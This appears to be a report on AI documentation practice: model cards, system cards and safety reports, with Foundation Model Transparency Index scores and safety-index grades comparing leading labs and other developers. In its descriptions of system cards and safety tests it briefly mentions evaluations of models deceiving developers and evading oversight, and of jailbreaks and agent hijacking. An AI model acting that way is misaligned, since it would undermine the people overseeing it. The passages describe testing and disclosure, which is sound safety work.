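# How model cards, system cards and safety reports spread beyond the leading AI labs

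## What model cards, system cards and safety reports are

Model cards, system cards and safety reports are public documents in which AI developers describe what they have built, how they tested it and what can go wrong with it. A model card is a short, structured description of one trained model that explains what it is for, how its developers trained and tested it, and what its limits are. A system card is a longer document, usually published at release, that covers the tests, risks and safeguards of the model as customers will use it. "Safety report" is a looser term for any published account of tests for dangerous capabilities or harmful behaviour in a particular model, whatever its title.

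The best-known examples come from the leading labs, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which develop the strongest public models. The other developers, here called followers, range from large companies such as Alibaba and IBM to individuals who alter somebody else's model and upload the result. Meta, Amazon and xAI are borderline cases, and placing them in one group or the other can change the result of a comparison.

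### The model card

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), by eight researchers at Google and one at the University of Toronto, introduced the format and proposed that every released model come with a record of one to two pages. The team presented the paper at a conference in January 2019, so many later works give that year. They objected that systematic errors came to light only after companies had put models into use. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and she and her collaborators later showed that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. A buyer could have learned little of this from the documentation of the time.

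The proposed card has nine sections:

- model details: developer, date, version, type, licence and a contact address
- intended use, including uses the model does not suit, on the pattern of warning labels on food and toys
- factors that may change performance, such as groups of people, types of camera or lighting
- metrics: the measures of error and the reasons for choosing them
- evaluation data
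- training data
- quantitative analyses
- ethical considerations
- caveats and recommendations

The quantitative analyses were central to the proposal. Mitchell and colleagues wanted "disaggregated" results, meaning separate figures for each relevant group or condition and for combinations such as age with gender. A single average can hide differences between groups. If a face classifier errs on 5% of 900 younger faces and 20% of 100 older ones, it makes 45 + 20 = 65 errors on 1,000 faces. Someone who saw only the overall error rate of 6.5% would not know that the classifier fails on one older face in five.

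"Model Cards for Model Reporting" includes an example card for a classifier that detects smiles in photographs, tested on a public set of celebrity portraits. The false discovery rate, the share of "smiling" verdicts that are wrong, was much higher for older men than for other groups. Men as a whole had a higher false negative rate, the share of real smiles that the classifier misses. Based on these results, the team advised that the model might suit an application that picks out fun moments from a photo album, but might be a poor choice for a diverse audience. The card could not report error rates by skin type, a known source of error in face software, because the portraits had no labels for it, so it could only list the gap as a caveat.

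A second example, a classifier for toxic comments, showed why cards need updating. Version 1 performed badly on text containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", but version 5 did much better, so a card written for version 1 would have been inaccurate for version 5.

Mitchell and colleagues gave developers a lot of discretion over what to disclose. Where training data was proprietary, they accepted basic details about its distribution, and they wrote that the card should not force anyone to reveal training techniques. They also conceded that a card is only as reliable as the person who writes it, and thought it unlikely that standards would soon become strict enough to prevent misleading cards. They therefore wanted other checks alongside the card, including third-party audits.

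Two related proposals date from the same period. "Datasheets for Datasets", by Timnit Gebru (also a co-author of the model card paper) and others, borrows a practice from the electronics industry, where components come with a sheet listing their tested properties. A datasheet describes how a dataset was built and what it was intended for. IBM's FactSheets describe an AI service, which may combine several models. Mitchell and colleagues expected developers to attach such documents to a model card, which would stay with the trained model.

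### How the card became a platform default

Hugging Face, the largest public platform for sharing models, spread the format well beyond Google. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) links its adoption there to the arrival of the original model card paper's authors from Google. According to Hugging Face's documentation, *Model Cards*, a card is a text file named README.md in the same folder as the model, and the platform displays it as the model's page. The file begins with metadata in a fixed format, with fields for language, licence, training datasets and any earlier model it builds on. Free text for human readers follows.

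Visitors can filter the catalogue by the fields in the header, and the platform uses the header to show the licence and link the datasets. Many software libraries fill in part of the header automatically when a user uploads a model, so a model can have a card, in the sense of a file with some valid metadata, even if nobody has written anything about the model.

Hugging Face tells users in its tutorial *Building a model card* that they can publish without a card or leave sections out, though it recommends filling in as many as possible. Its fullest guidance, the *Annotated Model Card Template*, goes through the card field by field and labels some fields "optional". These include the "Societal Impact Assessment", where a developer would describe tests for harm to children, non-consensual sexual imagery, or violence. "Bias, Risks, and Limitations" has no such label, but the difference matters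 little because the whole card is voluntary, and Chae and colleagues count the risk sections as optional too.

The annotated template also shows how much work a complete card takes. Hugging Face divides the work among a developer, a project organiser and a "sociotechnic", someone such as a lawyer or ethicist who can analyse how technology and society interact. The sociotechnic is needed for the parts on bias and risk. One person may fill all three roles, and a hobbyist who publishes an altered model usually has to. In Hugging Face's user studies, people rated the section on bias, risks and limitations the hardest and longest to write. The original emphasis on disaggregated results has also weakened. Hugging Face still recommends them, but says in the template that developers mostly use the evaluation section for aggregate benchmark scores.

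### System cards, risk reports and safety frameworks

Unlike a smile detector, which has one function, the image generators and chatbots that companies began releasing to large audiences in 2022 had many, and their makers could not list them all in advance. According to *EvalCards* (2025), a proposal for standard reporting of test results, the original model card guidance predates general-purpose models, and the template has a heading for ethical considerations but no dedicated structure for safety evaluations and risk assessments.

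OpenAI published a system card with its image generator DALL·E 2 in April 2022 and another with the language model GPT-4 in March 2023. Other large developers took up the form, and *MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an evolution from model cards and data cards to "comprehensive System Cards". In the card for its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI defines a system card as a detailed report of its work to understand and mitigate safety risks before deployment. The report covers tests for dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or hacking, and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave or assist with harm. It also describes the safeguards around the model.

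A system card covers a model's safeguards as well as the trained model itself. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of September 1 describes two products, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. They have identical weights, the numbers that training produces, so a description of the trained model alone would not distinguish them. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that block high-risk requests in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted users.

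A safety framework is a company policy that states which risks the company tests for and what results would delay or stop a release. OpenAI calls its framework the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's main one is the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic also publishes risk reports on a separate schedule. A system card comes out with each release and covers the new model, while a risk report covers all the company's models at a given date and discusses the safeguards in depth. Anthropic presents its findings in the September card partly as changes to the August 2026 risk report.

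Anthropic's documents for Mythos 5.1 show how a framework and a card fit together. The framework contains a threshold called CB-1, which a model crosses if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. The card gives the results of Anthropic's tests against this threshold. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where the company had set 0.80 as the mark of notable capability. It scored 0.58 on a multiple-choice virology test with images, against an expert average of 0.221. Biology specialists who worked through weapons scenarios with the model gave its help a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4. Anthropic concluded that the model may cross CB-1 and applied its protections for that level, including classifiers that screen requests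 in real time.

The final step is the company's own judgement, which rests on uneven evidence. Two chemistry experts rated the model's help as comparable to that of a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. Anthropic also doubts that one of its automated tests, on evading the screening of DNA orders, meaningfully predicts what would work in a laboratory. It used outside testers but ran most of the evaluations in-house. A system card depends on the writer's integrity, as Mitchell and colleagues observed of a two-page model card, and it gives readers far more to check.

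### A template beside a system card

The table shows the fields of the Hugging Face template alongside the contents list of Anthropic's September card, which is more than 200 pages long.

| Subject | Hugging Face template | Anthropic system card | Only in the system card? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity of the model | Developer, funder, type, language, licence, base model | Introduction | No |
| Suitable and unsuitable uses | Direct, downstream and out-of-scope use | Usage policy | No |
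| Training data | One or two sentences, ideally with a link | Short section on data and process | No |
| Performance on ordinary tasks | Testing data, factors, metrics, results | Capabilities, about 40 pages | No |
| Bias | Free text | Tests of political even-handedness and social bias | No |
| Harm to users and children | Optional free text | Tests on harmful requests, child safety and mental health | In part |
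| Chemical and biological weapons | None | Expert exercises and automated tests | Yes |
| Automation of AI research | None | Tests and internal measures | Yes |
| Hacking ability | None | Four sets of capability tests | Yes |
| Attempts to break the safeguards | None | Internal and external testing | Yes |
| Misuse and hijacking of AI agents | None | Tests in coding, computer use and browsing | Yes |
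| Deception and evasion of oversight | None | Alignment assessment, about 50 pages | Yes |
| Welfare of the model itself | None | Interviews and tests of preferences | Yes |
| Hardware, hours and carbon emissions | Environmental impact | None | No (template only) |

"None" means that the template has no field or heading for the subject. An uploader could still put weapons tests under "Societal Impact Assessment", and Hugging Face mentions red-teaming as one way to approach that section. But filling in every field as written will not produce a test of dangerous capabilities, a threshold or an account of safeguards.

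The system card's added length goes mostly to tests of behaviour and capability, and it is not more detailed on every subject. Its contents list has no heading for energy use or model architecture. Anthropic describes the training data as a proprietary mix of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models, which is hardly more detail than Hugging Face asks hobbyists to give.

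OpenAI, Anthropic's nearest rival, covers fairly similar subjects. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has chapters on jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards), hallucinations, alignment and how well people can monitor the model's reasoning. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, includes assessments of biological, cyber and self-improvement capabilities. The format also seems to change little between releases. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the card for Anthropic's next version, goes through chapters with the same numbers and subjects as the earlier card.

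### Open-weight and derived models

Customers use a closed model by sending requests to computers the developer controls. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and run them. Chae and colleagues distinguish this from open source, where the training code and data are also public, and note that most open foundation models are only open-weight. Many followers release open-weight models, and leading labs sometimes do too. OpenAI has published gpt-oss, and Google has published Gemma.

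After release, the provider of a closed model can watch for misuse, tighten a filter or withdraw the product. Developers of open-weight models, as Chae and colleagues point out, often have no practical means to monitor or correct what others do with a model. Safeguards outside the weights, like those that separate Fable from Mythos, do not come with the download, so whoever runs the model has to supply replacements. To choose them sensibly, that person needs to know which tests the developer ran, which protections were switched on at the time, and where the model failed, and the card may be the only source of that information.

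This argument is limited because documentation helps people who want to deploy a model responsibly but does not stop those who want to misuse it. Chae and colleagues similarly argue that a card can inform people but cannot set boundaries or divide responsibility between the original developer and later ones. Developers do that with acceptable use policies, which state what people may not do with a model, and licences, which can make such terms legally binding.

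Open weights also let people make derived models. Hugging Face's metadata has a field for the base model and recognises four kinds of derivative. A fine-tuned model has had further training on new data. An adapter is a small set of additional weights that modifies a base model, and a quantized model is a copy that stores the weights at lower precision. A merge combines the weights of two or more models. Any of these changes can alter behaviour, so safety results for the original may not hold for the derivative, and the person who made the derivative may not have tested it.

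The base-model field records only part of a model's provenance (the earlier models, data and model outputs that shaped it). Developers also train models on text that other models wrote, or use another model's judgements as feedback during training. None of the four relationships describes that kind of influence, and Chae and colleagues report that developers rarely disclose it in any standard way. Someone who downloads such a model cannot tell whether the way it refuses requests comes from its own developer or from an earlier system, and cannot look up the relevant tests.

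Fuller documentation could spread from the leading labs to other developers in four ways. Platforms can build templates into the pages where people publish models, as Hugging Face has done. Outsiders can score companies publicly, as researchers at Stanford and other universities do with the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Developers can promise to publish documentation, or governments can require it, as the European Union and California now do for some of the largest models. Finally, developers can copy a leading lab's documents without being prompted by a template, score or rule.

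## How companies score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI) rates AI companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. Foundation models are large models, such as those behind chatbots, that people can adapt to many tasks. A team from Stanford and other universities has published three editions since 2023. The team asks every company the same questions, so readers can directly compare leading labs with followers, though each edition covers only about a dozen companies. The team accepts evidence from any document a company makes public, including model cards, system cards, technical reports and terms of service.

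### How a company earns a point

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) divides its 100 questions, called indicators, into three domains. The upstream domain has 34 indicators on what goes into a model, such as data, human labour, computing power and money. The model domain has 30, on the model's properties, capabilities, risks, safeguards and release. The downstream domain has 36, on who uses the model, what they may do with it, and how the company watches for problems after release. Each indicator is worth one point, with no partial credit.

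Some indicators are simple factual questions, such as "What is the cost of building the model?" Others concern a company's rules or planning, such as "Are risk thresholds disclosed?" and "Are the risks considered when developing the model disclosed?" Each indicator comes with an invented example of a good answer and notes on what counts as sufficient.

In the *DeepSeek Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, which runs the index, the Chinese developer DeepSeek earns the point for disclosing the risks it considered. It had published a page that named hallucination, privacy, copyright, data security and bias, among others. The next indicator, which is harder to meet, requires a company to test for risks before release, publish the results at the time of release, and give precise figures for most of the risks it has named. The example answer lists five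 attack success rates on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. The scorers found no such results for DeepSeek and gave it 0.

The index awards points for disclosure, regardless of what the company's practices are. A company can earn the point for risk thresholds by explaining which harmful outcomes it scores, how it scores them and what result would block or delay a release, or by stating that it uses no explicit thresholds. Similarly, it can earn the point for outside testing before release by naming the testers and describing the terms and any payments, or by saying that no outsider tested the model. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe or that anyone tested it thoroughly.

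A developer can earn a point with modest detail. One upstream indicator covers how a developer acquires its data. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* gives Anthropic the point for a passage in the Claude 4 system card that lists public web data, non-public data from third parties, data from labelling services and paid contractors, data from users who opted in, and data generated at the company. DeepSeek wrote that the base model for R1 was trained only on web pages and e-books, and wrote elsewhere that it licensed some data. It got no point because the scorers could not tell whether it had crawled the web itself or used existing collections, or where all the data for the later stages of training came from.

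For the 2025 edition, the team asked 23 companies to report on their flagship model against every indicator. Seven agreed: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. They had four weeks, with up to two more on request, and could include facts they had never published, which became public with the report. The team then wrote reports itself for six companies it considered too important to leave out: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. It searched company websites, code repositories, model cards, papers and regulatory filings, with a Chinese speaker on the team covering those in Chinese.

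The researchers also ran a search agent built on Anthropic's Claude 4. For the average company, the agent found additional material on 13 indicators and missed material that the researchers had found on 8. Much of the additional material concerned downstream matters, where the relevant facts are scattered across many web pages. A manual search alone would evidently have missed some public information, especially for Alibaba and Mistral. The agent also returned irrelevant passages that looked relevant, so the team reviewed everything it found, and people set all the scores.

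Two team members separately scored each of the 1,300 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 89.4% and settled the other 138 by discussion. All companies, including those that had not written a report, then received their draft scores and had a week to send a first response. Companies clarified or corrected an average of 18.9 indicators each, and scores rose by an average of 9.71 points from draft to final version. AI21 Labs gained 19 points. Anthropic and DeepSeek also responded at this stage, though neither had written a report.

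The Stanford centre and its parent institute have partnerships with some of the companies in the index, including Google and IBM. Wan and colleagues disclose this and state that it did not affect the results. They also publish the evidence and the reason for every score, so outsiders can check each one for favouritism.

### Scores in the three editions

For the first edition, in October 2023, the team collected public information on 10 companies, which averaged 37 points. The top scores were between 47 and 54, according to *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). For the second edition, in May 2024, 14 companies submitted reports, and the average rose to 58 and the top score to 85. The third edition, in December 2025, covered 13 companies, and the average fell to 40.69. In July 2026, the index's results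 page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), still listed that edition as the latest.

The table gives the 2025 scores, with earlier ones where they exist. "Open" marks open-weight models. The last column shows who wrote the first version of the 2025 report.

| Company | Group | Model scored in 2025 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 report by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Follower | Granite 3.3 (open) | – | 64 | 95 | Company |
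| Writer | Follower | Palmyra X5 | – | 56 | 72 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | Follower | Jamba 1.6 (open) | 25 | 75 | 66 | Company |
| Anthropic | Leading lab | Claude 4 | 36 | 51 | 46 | Researchers |
| Google | Leading lab | Gemini 2.5 | 40 | 47 | 41 | Company |
| Amazon | Borderline | Nova Premier | 12 | 41 | 39 | Company |
| OpenAI | Leading lab | o3 | 48 | 49 | 35 | Company |
| DeepSeek | Follower | DeepSeek-R1 (open) | – | – | 32 | Researchers |
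| Meta | Borderline | Llama 4 (open) | 54 | 60 | 31 | Company |
| Alibaba | Follower | Qwen 3 (open) | – | – | 26 | Researchers |
| Mistral | Follower | Mistral Medium 3 | – | 55 | 18 | Researchers |
| Midjourney | Follower | Midjourney V7 | – | – | 14 | Researchers |
| xAI | Borderline | Grok 3 | – | – | 14 | Researchers |

Companies outside the leading labs have both the highest and the lowest scores. The top three are IBM and two companies that sell AI to businesses, Writer and Israel's AI21 Labs. Together they account for 233 of the 529 points earned by all 13 companies. The other ten averaged 29.6, so the published average of about 41 is well above what most of the companies scored.

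The three leading labs and the ten other companies happen to have the same average score, 40.7, but the leading labs score between 35 and 46, while the others range from 14 to 95. Medians better represent the typical company, at 41 for the leading labs and 31.5 for the rest. The seven clear followers, a group that excludes the borderline cases of Amazon, Meta and xAI, have a higher average of 46.1, but their median is still only 32.

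IBM scored 95, the highest in any edition. It earned all 34 upstream points and disclosed six things that no other company did, including the sources of its licensed data. IBM put the cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, including $4 million for data processing. The only other company to give a figure was Writer, which reported $7–8 million for its model. Midjourney and Mistral earned no upstream points, while Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI earned three at most.

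All 13 companies published terms of use, a log of changes to the model and a list of prohibited uses. None reported how far its training data overlapped with the questions used to test the model. Such overlap can inflate test scores, because the model may have been trained on the answers.

The sample leaves out many companies beyond the leading labs. Microsoft, Nvidia, Apple, Adobe, Cohere, Baidu and 01.AI declined to take part, and Stability AI and Zhipu AI did not reply. One company said it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. The index also does not cover universities, non-profit developers or individuals who upload models. All the models it scores date from mid-2025 or earlier.

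### The rise to 58 and the fall to 41

Much of the 21-point rise in 2024 came from a change in procedure. In 2023 the researchers looked for information that was already public, but in 2024 they asked companies to fill in a report, and the companies used it to publish new facts. Wan and colleagues count an average of 16.6 newly disclosed indicators per company. If each of those earned a point, the 2024 average would have been about 41 without them. New disclosures accounted for roughly half of the points earned by AI21 Labs, Writer and the German developer Aleph Alpha.

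Companies still disclosed new information. Several stated for the first time how much computation they had used in training, and others clarified how they enforced their usage policies. Some earned points more easily, by clarifying that they used no human labour to create training data. Many companies seem to have held back information because nobody had asked for it in a form they were willing to answer. The gains therefore depended on companies continuing to answer.

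The share of contacted companies that submitted reports fell from 74% in 2024 (14 of 19) to 30% in 2025 (7 of 23). Anthropic and Mistral both wrote their own reports in 2024 but left this to the researchers in 2025.

The set of companies also changed, which accounts for most of the 17-point fall in the published average. The nine companies in both editions fell by only 6 points on average, from 55.3 in 2024 to 49.2 in 2025. The other 11 points come from five companies with an average of about 63 leaving the index and Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI joining it with an average of 21.5.

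Among the seven companies that wrote their own reports in both years, the average score fell even less, from 56.0 to 54.1. Five of them scored lower, with Amazon losing 2 points, Google 6, AI21 Labs 9, OpenAI 14 and Meta 29. Gains by two followers, IBM (31 points) and Writer (16), offset most of those losses.

Even these figures are not directly comparable, because the team rewrote the indicators. Of the 100, only 9 stayed the same, 36 are adapted from old ones and 55 are new. Some became stricter. A company could once earn a point by describing its model's abilities in terms as broad as "text generation", but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained for. Others became easier, as the team now asks only for the five largest sources of each kind of data, and a company that lacks a fact can sometimes earn the point by naming the supplier that has it. Wan and colleagues did not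 rescore the 2024 reports under the new rules, so the totals alone cannot show how many of the lost points reflect harder questions. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* also notes the change in criteria.

Better evidence of a real decline comes from comparing what particular companies disclosed in each year:

- AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 that training had taken 6 × 10²³ operations and between 570,000 and 760,000 kilowatt-hours of energy, and gave an estimate of carbon emissions. In 2025 it gave none of these figures and referred instead to its computing suppliers' sustainability programmes. It also stopped disclosing the size of its training data, previously 1.2 trillion tokens (fragments of words).
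- OpenAI had named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider, but no longer did so. Its GPT-4 system card described how reviewers and automated systems detected misuse and how the company warned, suspended or banned users. The card for o3 has much less on enforcement.
- Meta had reported training on 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips. For Llama 4 it gave the type of chip and the total hours of use, but not the number of chips. It had also set out categories of risky behaviour in a technical report on Llama 2, and published no such report for Llama 4.

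These are clear withdrawals, since the companies had shown they could disclose the information and then chose not to for a newer model. Mistral's fall from 55 to 18 is harder to interpret because the team scored an open-weight model, Mistral 7B, in 2024 and a closed one, Medium 3, in 2025, and Mistral did not write the second report. Its lower score therefore reflects a different product, less participation and perhaps more secrecy.

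Wan and colleagues give examples of such withdrawals but no total. The decline looks real at Meta and OpenAI and partly real at AI21 Labs. The typical company's behaviour changed much less than the 17-point fall in the average suggests. For the six companies scored in every edition, the average rose from 35.8 to 53.8 and then fell to 43.0, still above where it began.

### Disclosure of risks and safeguards

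Most of the 100 indicators have little to do with safety, so a company can score well overall by being open about data and hardware. Ten deal directly with a model's risks and the measures a developer takes to reduce them (mitigations). The table shows which companies earned each point. Wan and colleagues name the companies for most of the indicators, and the rest can be worked out by elimination from their subtotals for each company.

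| Disclosure | Leading labs | Borderline | Followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of risks considered | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Amazon, Meta | AI21 Labs, DeepSeek, IBM, Writer |
| Results of risk tests, published at release | Anthropic, OpenAI | None | AI21 Labs, IBM |
| Code and prompts for repeating the risk tests | None | None | IBM |
| Outside testing before release, with its terms | None | None | IBM, Writer |
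| Numbers and types of contracted risk testers | Anthropic, OpenAI | Amazon | AI21 Labs, IBM |
| List of mitigations | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Amazon | AI21 Labs, DeepSeek, IBM, Writer |
| Which mitigation addresses which risk | Anthropic, OpenAI | Amazon | AI21 Labs, IBM |
| Measured effect of mitigations | Anthropic, OpenAI | None | IBM |
| Code and prompts for repeating the mitigation tests | None | None | None |
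| Protection of the weights against theft | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Amazon | AI21 Labs, IBM, Mistral, Writer |

The leading labs averaged 5.7 points on these ten indicators, compared with 2.8 for the other companies. Anthropic and OpenAI scored 7 each. Among the other companies, IBM scored 9, AI21 Labs 6, Writer 4, DeepSeek 2 and Mistral 1. Alibaba, Midjourney and xAI scored 0.

The size of the gap between the leading labs and the followers depends on how Amazon, Meta and xAI are classified. They earned 5, 1 and 0 points, and counting all three as leading labs lowers that group's average to 3.8, against 3.1 for the seven clear followers. Google also lowers the labs' average. It earned 3 points, for listing risks, listing mitigations and describing how it protects the weights, and none for publishing test results. It would be more accurate to say that Anthropic, OpenAI, IBM and AI21 Labs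 report on risks in some detail and the other nine companies mostly do not.

Twelve of the 13 companies published results on their models' capabilities, but only four published results on risks. Wan and colleagues suggest that this is because good capability scores help to sell a model, whereas disclosing a risk could help someone who later sues the company. When DeepSeek released R1, for example, it reported results on more than a dozen tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding, but none on the risks it had listed.

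A yes-or-no point also doesn't show how much a company has reported. For its risk tests, IBM gave seven scores from ATTAQ, a set of prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. The scores range from 0.81 to 0.87, where higher is better, and cover explicit content, deception, discrimination, harmful information, violence, substance abuse and leaks of personal data. No category is specifically about weapons or hacking, and the scores are for Granite 3.0, an earlier version than the one the team scored. IBM still got one point for them, the same as Anthropic got for the tests it published with Claude 4. IBM's 9 out of 10 therefore shows that it answered nearly every question about risk, but its testing may have been much shallower than a leading lab's.

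A company can earn the indicator for outside testing by saying that no outsider tested its model. IBM and Writer earned it and OpenAI and Anthropic did not, but this does not show that IBM and Writer had more independent scrutiny.

The indicator for theft protection is poorly suited to open-weight models, since anyone may copy their weights. DeepSeek could still have earned the point by stating that it takes no steps to protect its weights. Without this indicator, the leading labs average 4.7 points out of 9 and the clear followers average 2.6, so the indicator does not explain the gap between them.

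Companies' scores differ in a similar way on seven further indicators, which cover monitoring after release. These include whether outsiders can report flaws, whether researchers who test a model in good faith are safe from legal action, and whether the company discloses incidents of misuse. The leading labs earned an average of 4 points out of 7. IBM earned all 7, Writer 6 and AI21 Labs 5, but Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI earned none. These gaps matter more for Alibaba and DeepSeek because they can seldom monitor downloaded copies of their models.

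Seven companies disclosed risk thresholds, which the index scores as a separate indicator. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral, Midjourney and xAI were among the six that did not.

### Explanations for the differences

Wan and colleagues group the companies in several ways and compare the groups' scores. Because there are only 13 companies, one unusual score can determine the result, as IBM's often does.

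Scores are most clearly linked to effort. The seven companies that wrote their own reports average 54.1, compared with 25.0 for the six that did not. One reason is that a company can disclose facts that outside researchers could not find. For 59% of the upstream indicators, only companies that wrote their own reports earned the point. Practice in answering also helps; nearly all of IBM's answers follow the format of the examples the Index team supplied.

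The companies that declined to report may also be more secretive. To test this, the team looked at six indicators that a company can satisfy only with something already public, such as downloadable weights, a change log or terms of use. On these, the companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 points and the others 3.5. Willingness to fill in the form therefore does not explain the whole difference.

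Among the seven clear followers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs wrote reports and scored between 66 and 95, while the other four, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Mistral and Midjourney, did not and scored between 14 and 32. These figures don't show how those four would have scored if they had taken part. Anthropic did fairly well without writing a report. It scored 46, higher than four companies that wrote their own, although its staff engaged extensively with the researchers once they saw the draft.

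A company's score also seems to depend on the kind of customer it serves. The four that sell mainly to businesses (IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon) average 68. The seven that offer both a consumer app and a paid service for developers average 30.3, and the two consumer companies, Meta and Midjourney, average 22.5. A business that builds a product on a model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has reason to ask where the data came from and which tests the developer ran. IBM advertises its Granite models on these grounds.

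The business suppliers lead even among the seven companies that wrote their own reports. All four suppliers did so and averaged 68, while the other three companies averaged 35.7. Amazon is an exception among the suppliers, with a score of 39, slightly below Google's. One company that declined to take part argued that this type of transparency was inappropriate for companies focused on business customers. Pressure from business customers is a plausible explanation for the top three scores, but it evidently does not force every supplier to disclose.

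Whether a company releases its model weights is a poorer predictor of its score. The five open-weight developers average 50.0 and the eight others 34.9, but without IBM the open-weight average falls to 38.8. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, which Wan and colleagues consider the most prominent open-weight developers of 2025, average 29.7, less than the closed-weight companies. Releasing weights also earns some points almost automatically. DeepSeek received one for making its weights downloadable and another because the configuration file on Hugging Face describes the model's architecture in detail.

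Open weights make even less difference to disclosure about safety. On the ten risk and mitigation indicators, open-weight developers average 3.6 points and closed-weight developers average 3.4. Without IBM, the open-weight average falls to 2.3. People who download a model therefore cannot count on getting more safety information than customers of a closed service.

Five of the companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. They scored between 31 and 46, in the middle of the table. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a high one, and they know of no evidence that the Forum coordinates what its members disclose. Their suggestion is consistent with the totals, but the members differ more on individual indicators. OpenAI and Anthropic have the same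 result on 85 of the 100 indicators, while Meta shares results on fewer than 70 with each of the other four. On risks and mitigations, the members range from 1 point at Meta to 7 at Anthropic and OpenAI. DeepSeek, which is not a member, also has a similar total, one point above Meta's.

Eight companies had wholly or partly signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, one route to compliance with the EU's AI law. They average 45.0, and the five that had not signed average 33.8. Most of the 11.2-point difference comes from downstream disclosures such as usage policies, and without IBM's score it shrinks to about 4 points. The EU published the code after the 2025 scoring had begun, and Wan and colleagues, one of whom helped write it, believe it had not yet influenced the scores. More likely, companies already used to publishing policies were more willing to sign. A separate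 legal duty to publish a summary of training data may have more effect on later editions, because the team aligned its data indicators with the EU's template for that summary.

Companies based in the United States average 43.0, and the four based elsewhere average 35.5. Without IBM, the American average is 36.5. The two Chinese companies, Alibaba and DeepSeek, average 29. The researchers caution that they may have missed some Chinese documents and that their indicators may reflect Western ideas of accountability. For example, Chinese companies may work with their government on oversight in other ways. Alibaba and DeepSeek have the same result on 88 indicators, so their scores are almost a single observation of how large Chinese developers document their models.

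The Foundation Model Transparency Index concludes that transparency depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it. Stanford HAI contrasts this with industry-wide incentives. The strongest evidence is that upstream scores ranged from 0 to 34 out of 34 among companies in the same market in the same year. IBM scored all 34 points, which it could not have done if copyright lawsuits or competition made disclosure impossible.

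That argument assumes that disclosure harms every company about equally, which is doubtful. IBM was describing a model that cost $10 million. Google told the researchers that figures on computation, combined with details of a model's design and data, could reveal its methods to competitors and help attackers reverse-engineer its models. Anthropic called the missing information proprietary for 27 indicators. Companies have an interest in making such claims, and outsiders cannot easily check them. But if true, the claims would explain why developers disclose least about the models thought to have used the most computing power, a pattern Wan and colleagues observed. Trade secrets are a weaker excuse for withholding information about risk. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed more about risk than most of the followers did, even though they withheld nearly everything about their data and hardware.

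## How companies and agent builders score on safety and impact reporting

Only a tenth of the FMTI's questions deal directly with risks and developers' measures against them. Since November 2025, researchers have published four narrower reviews, which cover tests for dangerous capabilities, the safety of AI agents, effects on society, and what companies report after release. The leading labs score well above the followers on dangerous capability testing and agent safety. Their lead on social impacts is small, and Anthropic scores lower than half of the followers in the sample.

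### Expert grades for safety tests and frameworks

For the fourth edition of the *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts in AI research and governance graded nine companies from A to F. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, produces the index. Its staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026, mostly from public documents, and sent the companies a survey. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered it.

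Two of the index's six domains concern safety tests and frameworks. For risk assessment, the experts looked at six things:

- tests for dangerous capabilities
- elicitation, the techniques testers use to draw out everything a model can do
- human uplift trials, which compare how well people perform a harmful task with and without the model
- independent review of the company's own tests
- outside testing before release
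- rewards for people who report flaws

For safety frameworks, they looked at how a company identifies risks, sets thresholds, reduces risks and decides who is responsible.

The table gives both grades. The last column shows how many of five areas have published tests recorded in the institute's evidence sheets. The areas are chemical and biological weapons, hacking, automated AI research, misalignment (such as deceiving developers), and manipulation of people.

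| Company | Group | Model examined | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Areas tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Leading lab | Claude Opus 4.7 | C+ | B- | 5 |
| OpenAI | Leading lab | GPT-5.5 | C+ | C+ | 4 |
| Google | Leading lab | Gemini 3.1 Pro | C+ | C | 5 |
| Meta | Borderline | Muse Spark | D+ | C- | 4 |
| xAI | Borderline | Grok 4.1 | D- | D | 4 |
| Alibaba | Follower | Qwen 3.5 Max | F | D- | 0 |
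| Z.ai | Follower | GLM-5 | F | D- | 0 |
| DeepSeek | Follower | V4 | F | F | 0 |
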